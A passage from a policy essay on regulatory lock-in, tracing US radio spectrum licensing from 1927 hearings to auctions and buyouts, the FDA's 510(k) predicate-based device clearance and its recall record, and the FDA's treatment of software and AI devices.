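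The cases also bear on the third question, how the institution responded as the technology grew. They suggest that a clear defeat in court can lead to a new law sooner than a partial victory. Congress passed a new law ten months after Hoover's clear defeat in *Zenith*, because the airwaves had become unusable and everyone could tell why. The FCC's partial victories on cable and broadband let the agency get by under existing law and took pressure off Congress for decades. But the cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the Sixth Circuit's equally clear ruling on broadband led to no similar rush in the following year, perhaps because internet service kept working.

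People knew of a better option, a statute written for the new technology, for radio from 1922, for cable from 1959, when the FCC itself asked for one, and for broadband from 2015 at the latest. Each time, Congress had a draft and let it lapse. Bills on AI models have come much earlier, before any court has ruled on the FCC's theory, so if Congress leaves the matter to section 253, it will have less excuse than earlier Congresses did.

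## Rights given to the first users: radio licences

The Radio Act of 1927 gave the government the power over wavelengths that Hoover had lacked. It also set the rules for assigning them, which caused trouble long afterwards. The new Federal Radio Commission, whose work the FCC took over in 1934, gave free licences to applicants it thought would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". If several applicants wanted the same frequency, the commission compared them at a trial-like hearing and chose one. The winner did not own the frequency, but could use it for a few years at a time in the way the licence described.

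### What a licence holder stood to lose

By 1970 the most valuable licences were for television. According to *Governing complex externalities* (Hazlett, Palida and Weiss, 2023), such a licence required a station to send video to stationary sets, in the analogue format of 1941, and to earn its money from advertising. It also specified the transmitter's location, the height of its antenna, its maximum power and the exact 6-megahertz (MHz) band it could use. An owner could sell the station with its licence, and the FCC routinely approved such sales, but the buyer had to keep running a television station.

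Suppose a channel is worth $10 million to a television station and $50 million to a telephone company. If the station owned the frequency outright, it would sell, and both would gain. Under the fixed licence it cannot sell. The channel can change use only if the FCC takes it back, and then the station loses $10 million without compensation. The station therefore has good reason to spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to stop a change that would leave the country $40 million better off.

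Station owners have reason to defend a licence even if it was originally free, because its value becomes part of the station's price. In 1926 AT&T sold its New York station WEAF to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) for $1 million, of which $800,000 paid for the frequency, as Hazlett (1990) records in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*. AT&T kept the gain from the free licence, while RCA had paid full price and would lose money if the privilege ended. The economist Gordon Tullock later called this the transitional gains trap.

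The procedure also favoured existing licensees, who gained from delay. A newcomer with a new technology had to get the FCC to change its frequency plan, its technical rules or both, and then win a licence. Existing licensees could object at each stage, and they kept earning while the newcomer paid for engineers and lawyers. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a station could challenge a rival's licence in court because it stood to lose income, even though that loss was not by itself a reason for the FCC to refuse the licence.

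### Why Congress chose this system

The economist Ronald Coase thought Congress had simply made a mistake. *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) disputes the Supreme Court's argument that the government must choose who gets frequencies because there are too few for everybody. Coase replied that nearly everything is scarce, and prices usually settle who gets it. Two people can't grow wheat and park cars on the same field, yet nobody wants a commission to hand out fields. The law has to define rights so that users don't interfere with each other, but the government can then sell those rights to whoever will pay most. Coase thought officials had overlooked this, and that the use of prices had "never been seriously faced". His evidence was mostly what judges and officials had said in defence of the system, and they did talk as if no alternative existed. As late as 1958, the president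 of the broadcaster CBS said he had never considered auctions.

Hazlett found that people in the 1920s understood the alternative, property rights in frequencies, well. Owners were already selling stations with their frequencies, and a Commerce Department lawyer explained the practice to senators early in 1926. Two Washington stations that shared a wavelength divided the hours until one bought the other's time. That November a Chicago judge held, in *Tribune v. Oak Leaves*, that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first, and ordered a rival station to keep at least 50 kilohertz away. Courts had begun to create property in frequencies three months before Congress ruled it out.

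Hazlett explains radio licensing as a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted a duty to serve the public in return for protection from new competitors. Politicians, in his account, gained influence over radio that the constitutional guarantee of free speech would otherwise have denied them. In 1925 the broadcasters' own association asked for licensing based on public need, with "due consideration" for existing stations. An industry conference that year voted against widening the broadcast band. The new commission also refused to widen it in April 1927, and it returned established stations to their old frequencies.

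Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress knew what it was rejecting but dispute its motive. In the hearings and debates of 1924 to 1927, they found legislators repeatedly raising the danger that a few owners would control what Americans heard. Senator James Couzens asked whether one buyer could acquire every station in the Chicago district. Representative Luther Johnson said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, somebody could start another, but nobody could start another radio station once the frequencies had run out.

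Moss and Fein's best evidence is probably the act's limit on foreign ownership, which barred companies with more than a fifth of their voting stock in foreign hands from holding licences. The limit reduced the number of possible buyers for a station, and so presumably its price, which would be odd in a deal meant to enrich station owners. Moss and Fein concede that speeches can hide selfish motives, and that regulators favoured commercial broadcasters from the beginning.

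Moss and Decker, in *Regulatory Case Studies* (2014), reexamined the refusal to widen the band, which is some of the main evidence for the bargain. They found that radio manufacturers and listeners also supported the refusal, and that incumbent broadcasters were among the most divided groups on the question. According to ProMarket, the manufacturers feared that stations on new wavelengths would make their sets obsolete. Hazlett (2014) answered in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, a sequel to his 1990 article, that Congress had wanted the results of the 1927 law, because it re-enacted the whole law in 1934 after seven years of watching how the commission applied it. This argument seems weaker than he suggests, because legislators often copy a working law to avoid reopening old fights, whatever they think of its results.

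Coase's account fits the record least well. The other two are harder to separate, since a senator could sincerely fear a radio monopoly and also enjoy having broadcasters depend on Washington. The choice between them matters less for what came later, because both explain only why Congress wanted control over broadcasting, while the law covered all radio. Microwave links and car telephones therefore came under the same system of free and narrow licences, although they did not raise the political fears that broadcasting did.

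### Two technologies that had to wait

In 1934 Edwin Howard Armstrong was ready to deploy frequency modulation (FM), which gave much clearer sound than AM radio. He could not buy frequencies from someone who valued them less, so he had to go through the FCC. It licensed a limited number of FM stations in 1939, and listeners bought about 400,000 receivers before and during the war. In 1945 the FCC moved FM from 42–50 MHz to 88–108 MHz. The old receivers could not pick up the new band, and engineers had to redesign the equipment for higher frequencies. Hazlett and colleagues estimate that regulation held FM back for about 25 years. After the FCC let FM compete fully in the 1960s, its audience soon overtook AM's.

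That estimate probably overstates the regulator's effect, because the war stopped production of consumer radios for some of those years. The FCC also moved FM partly for technical reasons. Some engineers expected solar activity to carry distant signals into the lower band, though Armstrong disagreed, and the new band was two and a half times as wide. But the FCC did not have to weigh the loss to FM's owners and listeners as a buyer would have, because the 1927 law had denied licensees any ownership and the agency paid nothing for the move. Congress meant that rule to restrain powerful broadcasters, but here it hurt the new FM stations, while AM stations kept their band. In 1927 the radio commission had refused to widen the AM band because of "manifest inconvenience to the listening public", meaning the need to buy new sets, but the FCC moved FM in 1945 even though its listeners would need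 new sets too.

Mobile telephones were delayed longer. The first car-phone service, which began in St Louis in 1946, used powerful transmitters, so one conversation occupied a channel across a whole city. In the same decade, engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had the idea of dividing a city into small cells, each with a weak transmitter, so that the same channel could carry different calls a few miles apart.

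The FCC did not adopt a plan for cellular service until 1970, when it set aside 115 MHz of little-used television frequencies. It soon cut the cellular part to 40 MHz. In December 1977, the old car-phone service had about 143,000 users nationwide, sharing 44 channels totalling 2.5 MHz. The FCC awarded cellular licences for the first 30 markets at hearings between 1982 and 1984, and the rest between 1984 and 1989.

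Hazlett and colleagues think neither science nor a shortage of frequencies can explain such a slow start. That may be too strong for the 1950s, since a cellular network needs computers to pass a moving caller from one cell to the next. Part of the later delay came from a real dispute over whether AT&T, then a monopoly, should also get the new business. Still, the engineering did not require the roughly thirteen years that passed between the 1970 plan and the first commercial service.

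### From hearings to auctions

Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed auctioning licences in 1951. He took the idea from Abba Lerner's *The Economics of Control*, a book on how a socialist economy might use prices. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, replied that economists made such proposals "to amuse themselves". Coase found this reply so weak that it convinced him Herzel was right.

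People often overlook that Coase proposed more than auctions. An auction changes who gets a licence but not its terms, so the buyer of a television channel can still use it only for television. Coase therefore also wanted licence holders to be free to share frequencies, adjust power and hours, and trade with their neighbours. H. H. Goldin, an FCC official, predicted in 1965 that the idea would never enter the mainstream. He thought prices would be unworkable with millions of users and signals that carried for hundreds of miles.

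Many people in government had wanted at least to charge for licences. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, lists the attempts that failed:

- The radio commission itself proposed a schedule of fees in 1929, and a fee bill passed the House in 1932.
- Representative Henry Reuss introduced a bill to auction television licences in 1958.
- The FCC charged fees on its own authority in the 1970s, until the courts ruled that it lacked the power and made it refund the money.
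- President Carter called for auctions in 1979.
- From 1981 to 1993 the FCC and the White House budget office asked for auctions almost every year.

In 1981 Congress allowed the FCC to award licences by lottery instead of by hearing. The FCC had more than 1,400 cellular licences to award and could not hold a hearing for each. It received nearly 400,000 applications, many of them from firms that mass-produced the engineering documents an applicant needed. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on applying. Winners could sell their licences at once, which made the value of what they had been given easier to see than it had been under hearings. In 1989 the group that had drawn the Cape Cod licence sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

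Congress finally gave the FCC power to hold auctions in 1993. Hazlett argues that politicians valued free licences because they gave them influence over broadcasters, but that this mattered little with telephone companies. By the 1990s telephone licences had become far more valuable, and the government wanted the revenue. Congress protected existing licence holders by excluding broadcast television and radio from the auctions and barring the FCC from auctioning licences that were up for renewal. This is a clear example of layering, and probably the reason the bill could pass.

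The FCC opened its first auction of radio licences on July 25, 1994, offering ten national licences for paging services. The auction raised $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. The FCC had already begun to relax the terms of its licences. In 1988 it let cellular companies replace the analogue system it had required with any newer digital one. After 1993 it moved to flexible-use licences, which define a band and an area and let the holder choose the technology, services and tower sites. To launch the iPhone in 2007, Apple needed an agreement with AT&T's mobile network but no new frequency allocation from the FCC.

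Hazlett and colleagues count $230.3 billion in auction revenue for the US Treasury from 1994 to 2022. Total winning bids, including money that went to existing users for giving up their frequencies, came to $256.1 billion, nearly 96% of it for flexible-use licences. The three economists warn against crediting the new licences with all of the growth from 143,000 car phones to near-universal mobile phone ownership. The FCC also increased the spectrum for mobile services from 40 MHz in 1982 to 547 MHz by 2010, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. They claim only that private holders of flexible rights did not produce the chaos that Goldin and the Supreme Court had predicted. The evidence supports this claim, since far more people now use far more crowded frequencies and the networks manage most of the interference themselves.

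### Paying incumbents to leave

Auctions are simplest when the frequencies are empty, and by the 2000s few good empty frequencies were left. The FCC responded by using money from the new users to compensate the old ones. In an auction that ended in 2017, television stations could name a price for giving up their channels, and mobile companies bid for the freed frequencies. In the next large case, satellite companies agreed to clear part of the C-band, which they use to deliver programmes to television and radio stations, and mobile companies bought it in an auction that ended in 2021. Incentive payments and moving costs accounted for $12.8 billion of the bids in the television auction and $13.0 billion in the satellite one, together about a tenth of everything bidders had offered since 1994.

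The buyouts overcame Pierson's objection that nobody owns a statute, at least in one area of regulation. Once the FCC could sell a band, it could offer payment to the licence holders who were blocking its reuse.

The FCC is now using the same method to clear the upper C-band. In July 2026 it approved the auction of another 160 MHz as 3,248 flexible-use licences (Forrester, *FCC: New licensing scheme, C-Band auction*, 2026). Three satellite companies will share up to $6.3 billion in incentive payments, with 89% going to the largest, SES (Advanced Television, *FCC explains C-band incentives*, 2026). They will also recover the cost of moving, which the FCC puts at $4 billion to $5 billion. They receive the incentive payments only if they clear the band on schedule, and more than three-quarters of the money depends on the first deadline. Delay would therefore cost SES billions, whereas incumbents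 benefited from delay under the old hearings.

Critics can fairly object that the satellite companies never bought these frequencies at auction, so the public is paying to recover something it gave away. Payments on this scale may also encourage the next group of incumbents to hold out for more. But the cellular case suggests that a buyout of a tenth can be a much smaller loss than a decade or more without the service.

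### The lapse of 2023 and the auctions since

Congress gave the auction power an expiry date, renewed the power several times, and then let it lapse in March 2023 for the first time in thirty years. Part of the dispute over renewing it concerned frequencies just above 3.1 gigahertz, which the armed forces use for radar. During the lapse, the FCC said it could not issue licences that T-Mobile had already bought, and Congress passed a special law in December 2023 to release them.

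A law of December 2024 let the FCC hold one auction, of leftover mobile licences known as AWS-3, to help pay for removing Chinese equipment from American networks. In July 2025 Congress restored the FCC's general power to hold auctions until September 2034, ordered it to auction part of the upper C-band within two years, and put the disputed military frequencies off limits. The Pentagon has less to gain from a buyout than SES does, because a federal agency can recover its moving costs but can't keep a profit.

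The AWS-3 auction closed in June 2026 at $3.57 billion (SatNews, *$3.57 Billion Milestone*, 2026). The upper C-band auction will start on April 27, 2027 (SatNews, *FCC Sets April 27, 2027 Start Date for Upper C-Band Auction*, 2026), a little over two months before the legal deadline. Winners can begin service in the 75 largest markets in December 2030 and elsewhere in July 2031. Going from the vote to full use will take roughly five years, which is still slow but much quicker than it was for cellular.

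### A known alternative that waited

Licensing by hearing is a strong example of lock-in. The choice was arguably excusable in 1927, when Congress faced a new medium and had real worries about who would control it. It became harder to excuse after Herzel published a workable alternative in 1951, and was no longer excusable by 1981 at the latest, when the FCC itself was asking for auctions. Congress did not act until 1993, 42 years after Herzel's article, and the FCC was not the obstacle for the last twelve of those years.

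The FCC used its new power within a year, and went on to give mobile companies rights that work much like property. It did so under an act that still denies that anyone can own a frequency, so it has converted the old law to a new use as well as adding to it. The change is still partial, because most FCC licences, by number, are the narrow kind, and broadcasters kept their free ones. In principle, a future FCC could also take the flexibility back. If the test is whether errors are corrected within years, the system failed badly for four decades, though the fault lay mostly with the legislators who controlled the agency's powers.

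## Approval by comparison with an older product: the FDA's 510(k) route

In American medical device law, the first products became the standard for later ones. Since 1976 a company has been able to sell most new devices of moderate risk by showing the FDA that they are equivalent to something already on the market. The oldest of those products did not have to be shown to be safe before companies could use them for comparison.

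### Why Congress acted in 1976

The food and drug law of 1938 let the FDA go to court against a dangerous or fraudulent device, but only after it was on sale. Drug companies had to give the agency safety data before selling a new medicine, and from 1962 they needed its approval. President Kennedy proposed similar rules for devices that year. Congress was dealing with thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, so it passed the drug rules and promised to return to devices the following year, but it did not pass a device law until 1976.

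In the meantime the FDA stretched its old law by arguing that some devices were legally drugs, and unlike Hoover it won in court. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that a disc laboratories use to find out which antibiotic will work on an infection was a drug, even though it never touches a patient. The FDA also treated contact lenses, bone cement and pregnancy tests as drugs.

A government committee led by the heart specialist Theodore Cooper then reviewed the medical literature and estimated that devices had caused 10,000 injuries in ten years, 731 of them fatal, according to *The FDA*, a book chapter on the agency. Heart valves, pacemakers and intrauterine contraceptives accounted for most of the injuries.

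The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, did the most to move Congress. It went on sale in late 1970, and about two million American women used it. By 1975 the reported harm included at least 16 deaths, 25 miscarriages and many pelvic infections, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The manufacturer had known of the hazards for months before it acted in 1974. Congress also heard about failing pacemakers and eye infections after lens implants. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on May 28, 1976.

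### Thousands of devices already on sale

By then the FDA had counted some 8,000 devices on the market. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer until 1975 and one of the law's drafters, said that Congress had faced the problem of products already on sale three times, and that no solution had worked well. In 1958 it gave makers of food additives three years to win approval, then had to pass two more laws extending the deadline. In 1960 it let the FDA extend the deadline for colourings without limit, and fifty years later some were still on sale without approval. After the 1962 drug law the FDA had to review 8,000 old applications, and 48 years later it still had not settled the status of 20 products.

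A Senate bill would have given makers of existing devices up to five years to win approval. Hutt thought the FDA had too few people to meet that deadline. The bill would also have given those makers a five-year monopoly.

Congress let old devices stay on sale without a fixed deadline, and let new devices join them if they were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. It also told the FDA to sort every type of device into one of three classes.

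- **Class I** covers simple products such as tongue depressors. Rules that apply to all devices, on matters such as honest labelling and clean manufacture, are enough to make them reasonably safe.
- **Class II** covers products that need more than this, such as powered wheelchairs. The 1976 law expected the FDA to write a performance standard for each type.
- **Class III** covers products that sustain life or carry serious risk, such as pacemakers, where too little is known to write adequate rules. They need premarket approval (PMA), in which the company must give the FDA evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

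Any device new after 1976 went into Class III automatically unless it was equivalent to an older one. Section 510(k) of the amended law required companies to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device. Hutt said the drafters wrote it as a reporting duty, so that the FDA would know what was on the market. Old Class III devices, and new ones equivalent to them, could stay on sale only until the FDA called for full applications for their type. The Institute of Medicine called the arrangement a "short-term expedient".

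### How the FDA decides that two devices are equivalent

The 1976 law did not define equivalence. A House committee report said that a change in materials, design or energy source would normally put a device in Class III. The FDA was more generous than that, and in 1990 Congress wrote a test into the law that largely matched the agency's practice. The company first names a predicate, the older device it wants to be compared with, and the FDA then works through these steps:

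1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it is not equivalent.
2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, it is equivalent.
3. If there is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or another feature, does the change raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? If so, it is not equivalent.
4. If the questions are the same, do the company's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate? The FDA may ask for clinical data here, though it usually does not.

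A company might name a glass thermometer as the predicate for an electronic one. Both measure body temperature, so they have the same use. The technology differs, but the main question is still how accurate the reading is, and the company can answer it by testing the two side by side. A sensor implanted under the skin would raise new questions, such as whether it causes infection, and would fail at the third step.

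A device that passes this review is cleared by the FDA, which means only that it is as safe and effective as the older device it was compared with. The Supreme Court relied on this in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which let a patient sue the maker of a cleared pacemaker lead under state law. In 2008 the Court barred most such suits over devices with full approval. Lawsuits therefore give patients with cleared devices some of the protection that the review does not.

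### How a stopgap became the main route

In 1987 the FDA told Congress that its staff needed an average of more than 1,200 hours to review a premarket approval (PMA) application and about 20 to review a 510(k) notice. The agency was receiving more than 5,000 notices and about 100 PMA applications a year. The Institute of Medicine calculated that moving 1% more of the new products to full review could have required 25 more employees.

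Performance standards looked likely to take even more staff time. The FDA estimated 40 staff-years for each, and it had put about 1,100 types of device in Class II, so a standard for every type would have taken about 44,000 staff-years. The law also required five separate public notices for every standard. The FDA issued none between 1976 and 1990, so Class II lacked the standards that were supposed to define it. By 1987, the agency also had not called for full applications for any of about 140 old Class III types.

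Officials therefore interpreted equivalence broadly and let companies trace it back to 1976 through a chain of later devices, a practice that critics called "piggybacking". More than 80% of the new Class III devices reached the market this way. The FDA found devices not equivalent in only 1.7% of the notices it received from 1976 to 1982, and in 1.9% from 1989 to 1996. A congressional report in 1993 alleged an unofficial policy of refusing no more than 2%, but gave no source. The rejection rates understate the screening, since about another fifth of the notices from 1989 to 1996 never received a final decision, often because the company withdrew or did not answer questions.

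This was conversion, since the FDA turned a duty to report into a form of approval without any change in the law. In 1983 a House subcommittee criticized device regulation in a report called *The FDA's Neglected Child*. The same year Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, recommended that the FDA examine safety data for the riskier new Class II devices. The FDA refused, saying Congress had meant the notices only for sorting devices. That was a fair reading of the law, but it left nobody responsible for checking whether those devices were safe.

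Congress then built on the practice. In 1990 it expressly allowed companies to use devices cleared after 1976 as predicates. In 1997 it exempted most Class I devices from 510(k) notices and told the FDA to ask for the "least burdensome" evidence from the rest. Since 2002 companies have paid fees that fund part of the reviews. In return, the FDA commits to performance goals, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Each renegotiation gives both sides more reason to keep the 510(k) route.

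The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives the latest submission numbers. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, used the agency's public databases to count the devices it authorised in 2025, and the FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* lists the review goals.

| Route | What the company must show | Submissions, fiscal 2025 | Authorised, 2025 | Review goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is equivalent to one already marketed | 4,151 | 3,238 | 90 days |
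| De Novo | A new type of device has risks that Class I or II rules can control | 69 | 27 | 150 days |
| PMA | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective | 90, including major changes to approved devices | 41, new devices only | 180 days |

The goals don't count the time the FDA spends waiting for a company's answers. With that time included, the average 510(k) decision took 139 days for submissions from fiscal 2024, while the average PMA decision took 302 days for submissions from fiscal 2023. About 96% of the submissions in the table were 510(k) notices, including those for most software and AI devices. Many simple products need no review at all, and in 2011 the Institute of Medicine estimated that they made up two-thirds of devices entering the market.

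### Small differences along a chain

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the FDA accepts a device that is up to 3% worse than its predicate on some measure, such as how long an implant lasts. The next company uses that device as its own predicate, and so on. After ten steps the measure could have fallen to

0.97^10 ≈ 0.74

of its original value. The tenth device would be about 26% worse than the first, though no single step looks large. If the FDA compared every device with the first one instead, the total loss could never exceed 3%. The FDA does not use a 3% rule, and many devices improve from one generation to the next, so 26% is what such a rule would permit, and real chains may not come near it.

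The chains also reinforce themselves, much like Arthur's urn, because every cleared device can serve as a predicate for others. The FDA generally has to accept any legally marketed device a company picks as its predicate. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that if the agency wrongly cleared a device in the 1980s, the law obliges it to clear an equivalent one decades later.

Artificial hips are the best-documented case. In some models the ball and the socket were both metal, and they shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, made one of these, the ASR. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices. Regulators had never assessed many of these for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some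 because of poor results. The number of ancestors grows quickly because a company can cite several predicates for one device. At 2.6 predicates per device, the average in a later study, four generations would give more than 70 ancestors if none overlapped.

The three researchers thought a clinical trial might have caught the problem. They noted, in a passage quoted by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, that Australia's national register of joint replacements already showed an unusually high rate of repeat operations after nine months. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted it in about 93,000 people. In May 2011 the FDA ordered all makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how patients with the implants were doing, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

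Metal-on-metal hips were an old Class III device type, for which 510(k) notices were supposed to be temporary. The FDA did not require full applications for them until 2016, forty years after the law passed.

### Evidence from recalls

Researchers study hips like the ASR because they failed, so a single disaster can't show how well the whole route works. Two studies published together in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 looked at many more devices.

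Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract the predicates from public records of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 4,007 of them, or 11.4%. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than those whose predicates had none. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 15.8 points, because only 0.8% of the devices were in the first group.

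*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious, unlike Class I devices, which carry the least risk. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices with other predicates.

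Neither study proves that a bad predicate causes a bad device. Some types of product, such as infusion pumps, may go wrong more often, and their makers naturally cite other pumps. But the FDA could use the link as a warning sign even without knowing the cause. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Robles, 2026) proposes combining human reviewers with an algorithm to make clearance decisions.

According to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 serious recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the route. This comparison is misleading because it sets five years of recalls against roughly thirty years of clearances, at about 4,000 a year. Diana Zuckerman, the centre's president, answered that the problem was ongoing and fairly easy to identify.

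The FDA is right that serious recalls are rare. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 197 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 had been recalled, but only 11 of these recalls were Class I, the most serious kind. Full approval, the stricter route, doesn't catch every fault either. In a study by Mooghali and colleagues, reported by RAPS in August 2026, more than a third of 193 fully approved high-risk devices later had serious recalls. Those devices are riskier to begin with, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 510(k) ones. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist and co-author of the hip study, told her university, UCSF (2013), that even full approval does not always involve randomised trials.

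Recalls are also a poor measure of harm, since someone has to notice a fault and report it. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found injuries and other adverse events were undercounted by at least 12,000 because the FDA had accepted incomplete, inaccurate and late reports from some companies. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices, of which only 17.5% had any published research. The low number of known injuries is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

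### Advice to replace the route

In 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation. The committee reported in July 2011 that the route could not reliably test safety, because the law required only a comparison with earlier devices, most of which had never been tested individually. It found that 99.5% of the notices involving new technology that the FDA decided between 2005 and 2007 had passed. It recommended that the FDA stop investing in the route and gather information to design a replacement, which Congress should then enact.

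The committee saw no public-health crisis, and thought decades of clinical use gave some confidence in the older devices. But it said the available data were too poor to tell whether cleared devices were safe, or whether the route helped or hindered innovation.

The Institute of Medicine's proposal to scrap the 510(k) route was not adopted. Most of the device industry condemned it, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Institute of Medicine Report on the FDA 510(k) Device Clearance Process* (2011). McCarty (2011) reported in *IOM's proposal to scrap the 510(k) is kaput* that Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said the process "should not be eliminated". The agency asked for public comments and said that the advice was not binding and that a new framework might need a new law, according to *Cardiac Interventions Today*. Congress kept the route when it renewed the FDA's device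 user fees in 2012.

Defenders of the route had a good case for a light review of small changes to a safe product, but not for using a product with a known design fault as the standard for another. They pointed to the small number of serious recalls, and companies complained that reviews were already too slow. The Institute of Medicine accepted that large trials are harder for devices than for drugs. Manufacturers improve devices in small steps every few years, and many devices serve too few patients for a trial to detect rare harms. If each new version of a catheter needed full approval, doctors would have to wait longer for it and some companies would not bother to make it.

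### Repairs since 1997

De Novo, the second route in the table, is the most useful repair. Congress created it in 1997 for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Before that, a device without a predicate went into Class III however harmless it was, unless the FDA went through a slow reclassification. Under De Novo, the agency assesses the device itself and puts it in Class I or II. Later companies can then use it as a predicate, so their chain of comparisons starts from a device the FDA has examined. Until 2012, most companies had to file a 510(k) notice and have it refused before they could apply. One remaining flaw is that a company with a pending request loses its eligibility if a rival's similar device gets through first, because a predicate then exists. According to RAPS, companies raised the problem of these "second-place finishers" in the current fee talks.

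The FDA has had less success in changing which predicates companies choose. In April 2018 it proposed letting some companies show that a device meets published performance criteria instead of comparing it directly with a predicate. Shuren expected this to become the "pathway of choice" for many companies, according to Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future*. The FDA has since published criteria only for certain well-understood products, such as urinary catheters and bone screws, and nearly all other manufacturers still use a predicate.

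Later in 2018 the FDA suggested steering companies towards predicates no more than ten years old. Regulatory experts thought any age limit would be arbitrary, and some said the FDA would need Congress's approval, according to Citeline's *An FDA Age-Based Predicate Policy Would Be Arbitrary, Reg Experts Complain*. Data collected since then support the critics. Everhart and colleagues found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older, perhaps because faults in older predicates have had more time to come to light. In 2023 the FDA issued better-targeted, non-binding draft guidance that advised companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

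Most of the changes under discussion in 2026 concern speed. In February the FDA proposed exempting more types of Class II device from premarket notification, according to PolicyRisk's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2026). The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that the draft fee agreement for 2028 to 2032 would add a faster way to get follow-up advice before applying and a $2,000 fee for some first requests.

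### Was this lock-in?

Congress made a reasonable choice in 1976. It faced thousands of untested products, the deadlines in three earlier laws had failed, and it had a small agency to do the work. The route Congress created has been good at letting useful devices through, which the radio commission never managed with new technologies.

It is harder to say whether, by Liebowitz and Margolis's test, keeping the whole route was an error. The Institute of Medicine committee named no specific alternative and said the information needed to design one did not exist. Full approval for every Class II device would cost a great deal, and the recalls of approved devices suggest it would still miss many faults.

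The case for lock-in is much stronger for particular parts of the route. The FDA knew from the start that it was supposed to call for full applications for the old high-risk types, yet in 2011 it was still clearing 25 types of Class III device by comparison. Congress could have given it the staff to do this work, and the agency could have begun with implants. The use of recalled predicates looks remediable too. Only about 6% of the devices Everhart and colleagues studied had a predicate under recall, so even a complete ban would have affected few companies, and one limited to design faults fewer still. The FDA has offered advice instead, partly because a binding ban would probably need Congress to change the law.

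## Rules that assume a finished product: software and AI at the FDA

The 510(k) comparison covers one fixed version of a device, offered for one stated use. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. This suits an artificial hip, because the hip a surgeon implants is the one the company described in its notice. Software companies, however, expect to keep changing a product after they sell it, and the makers of general AI models don't commit to any one use.

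### Frequent versions and open-ended uses

A company must file a new notice if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule's examples are changes in design, material, chemical composition, energy source and manufacturing process, most of which apply to hardware. A software company can correct a spelling mistake on a screen without filing, but retraining an AI model on new scans is a bigger change because it can alter the device's answer for every patient.

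The average 510(k) decision takes 139 days, so a company that improved its model every month and filed each time would have four newer versions waiting when the FDA cleared the first. It could file once a year instead, but hospitals would then keep using a model that the company already knew how to improve.

Products with open-ended uses are a harder problem. The law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body. That wording has held up well as a description of technology, and the FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995. But the definition depends on the maker's intention, which the FDA infers mainly from the company's labels and advertising. The intended use also determines which older device can serve as the comparison and what reviewers test. Reviewers can check a tool that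 looks for collapsed lungs against a few hundred X-rays with known diagnoses, but they can't do the same for a model that answers questions about anything from rashes to tax returns.

### Software that Congress took out of the law

Congress first dealt with software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed several kinds from the device definition, including programs that run a hospital's administration, store patient records or encourage a healthy lifestyle. The act also removed software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient, provided the professional can independently review the reasons for them and the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.

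| Software | Is it a device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing system | No | The 2016 act excludes administrative support |
| App that encourages people to walk more | No | It promotes a healthy lifestyle and has no link to a disease |
| Program that suggests treatments to a doctor and shows its reasons | No | The doctor can check the recommendation |
| Program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
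| App that tells a patient with diabetes how much insulin to take | Yes | It guides treatment, and its user is a patient |
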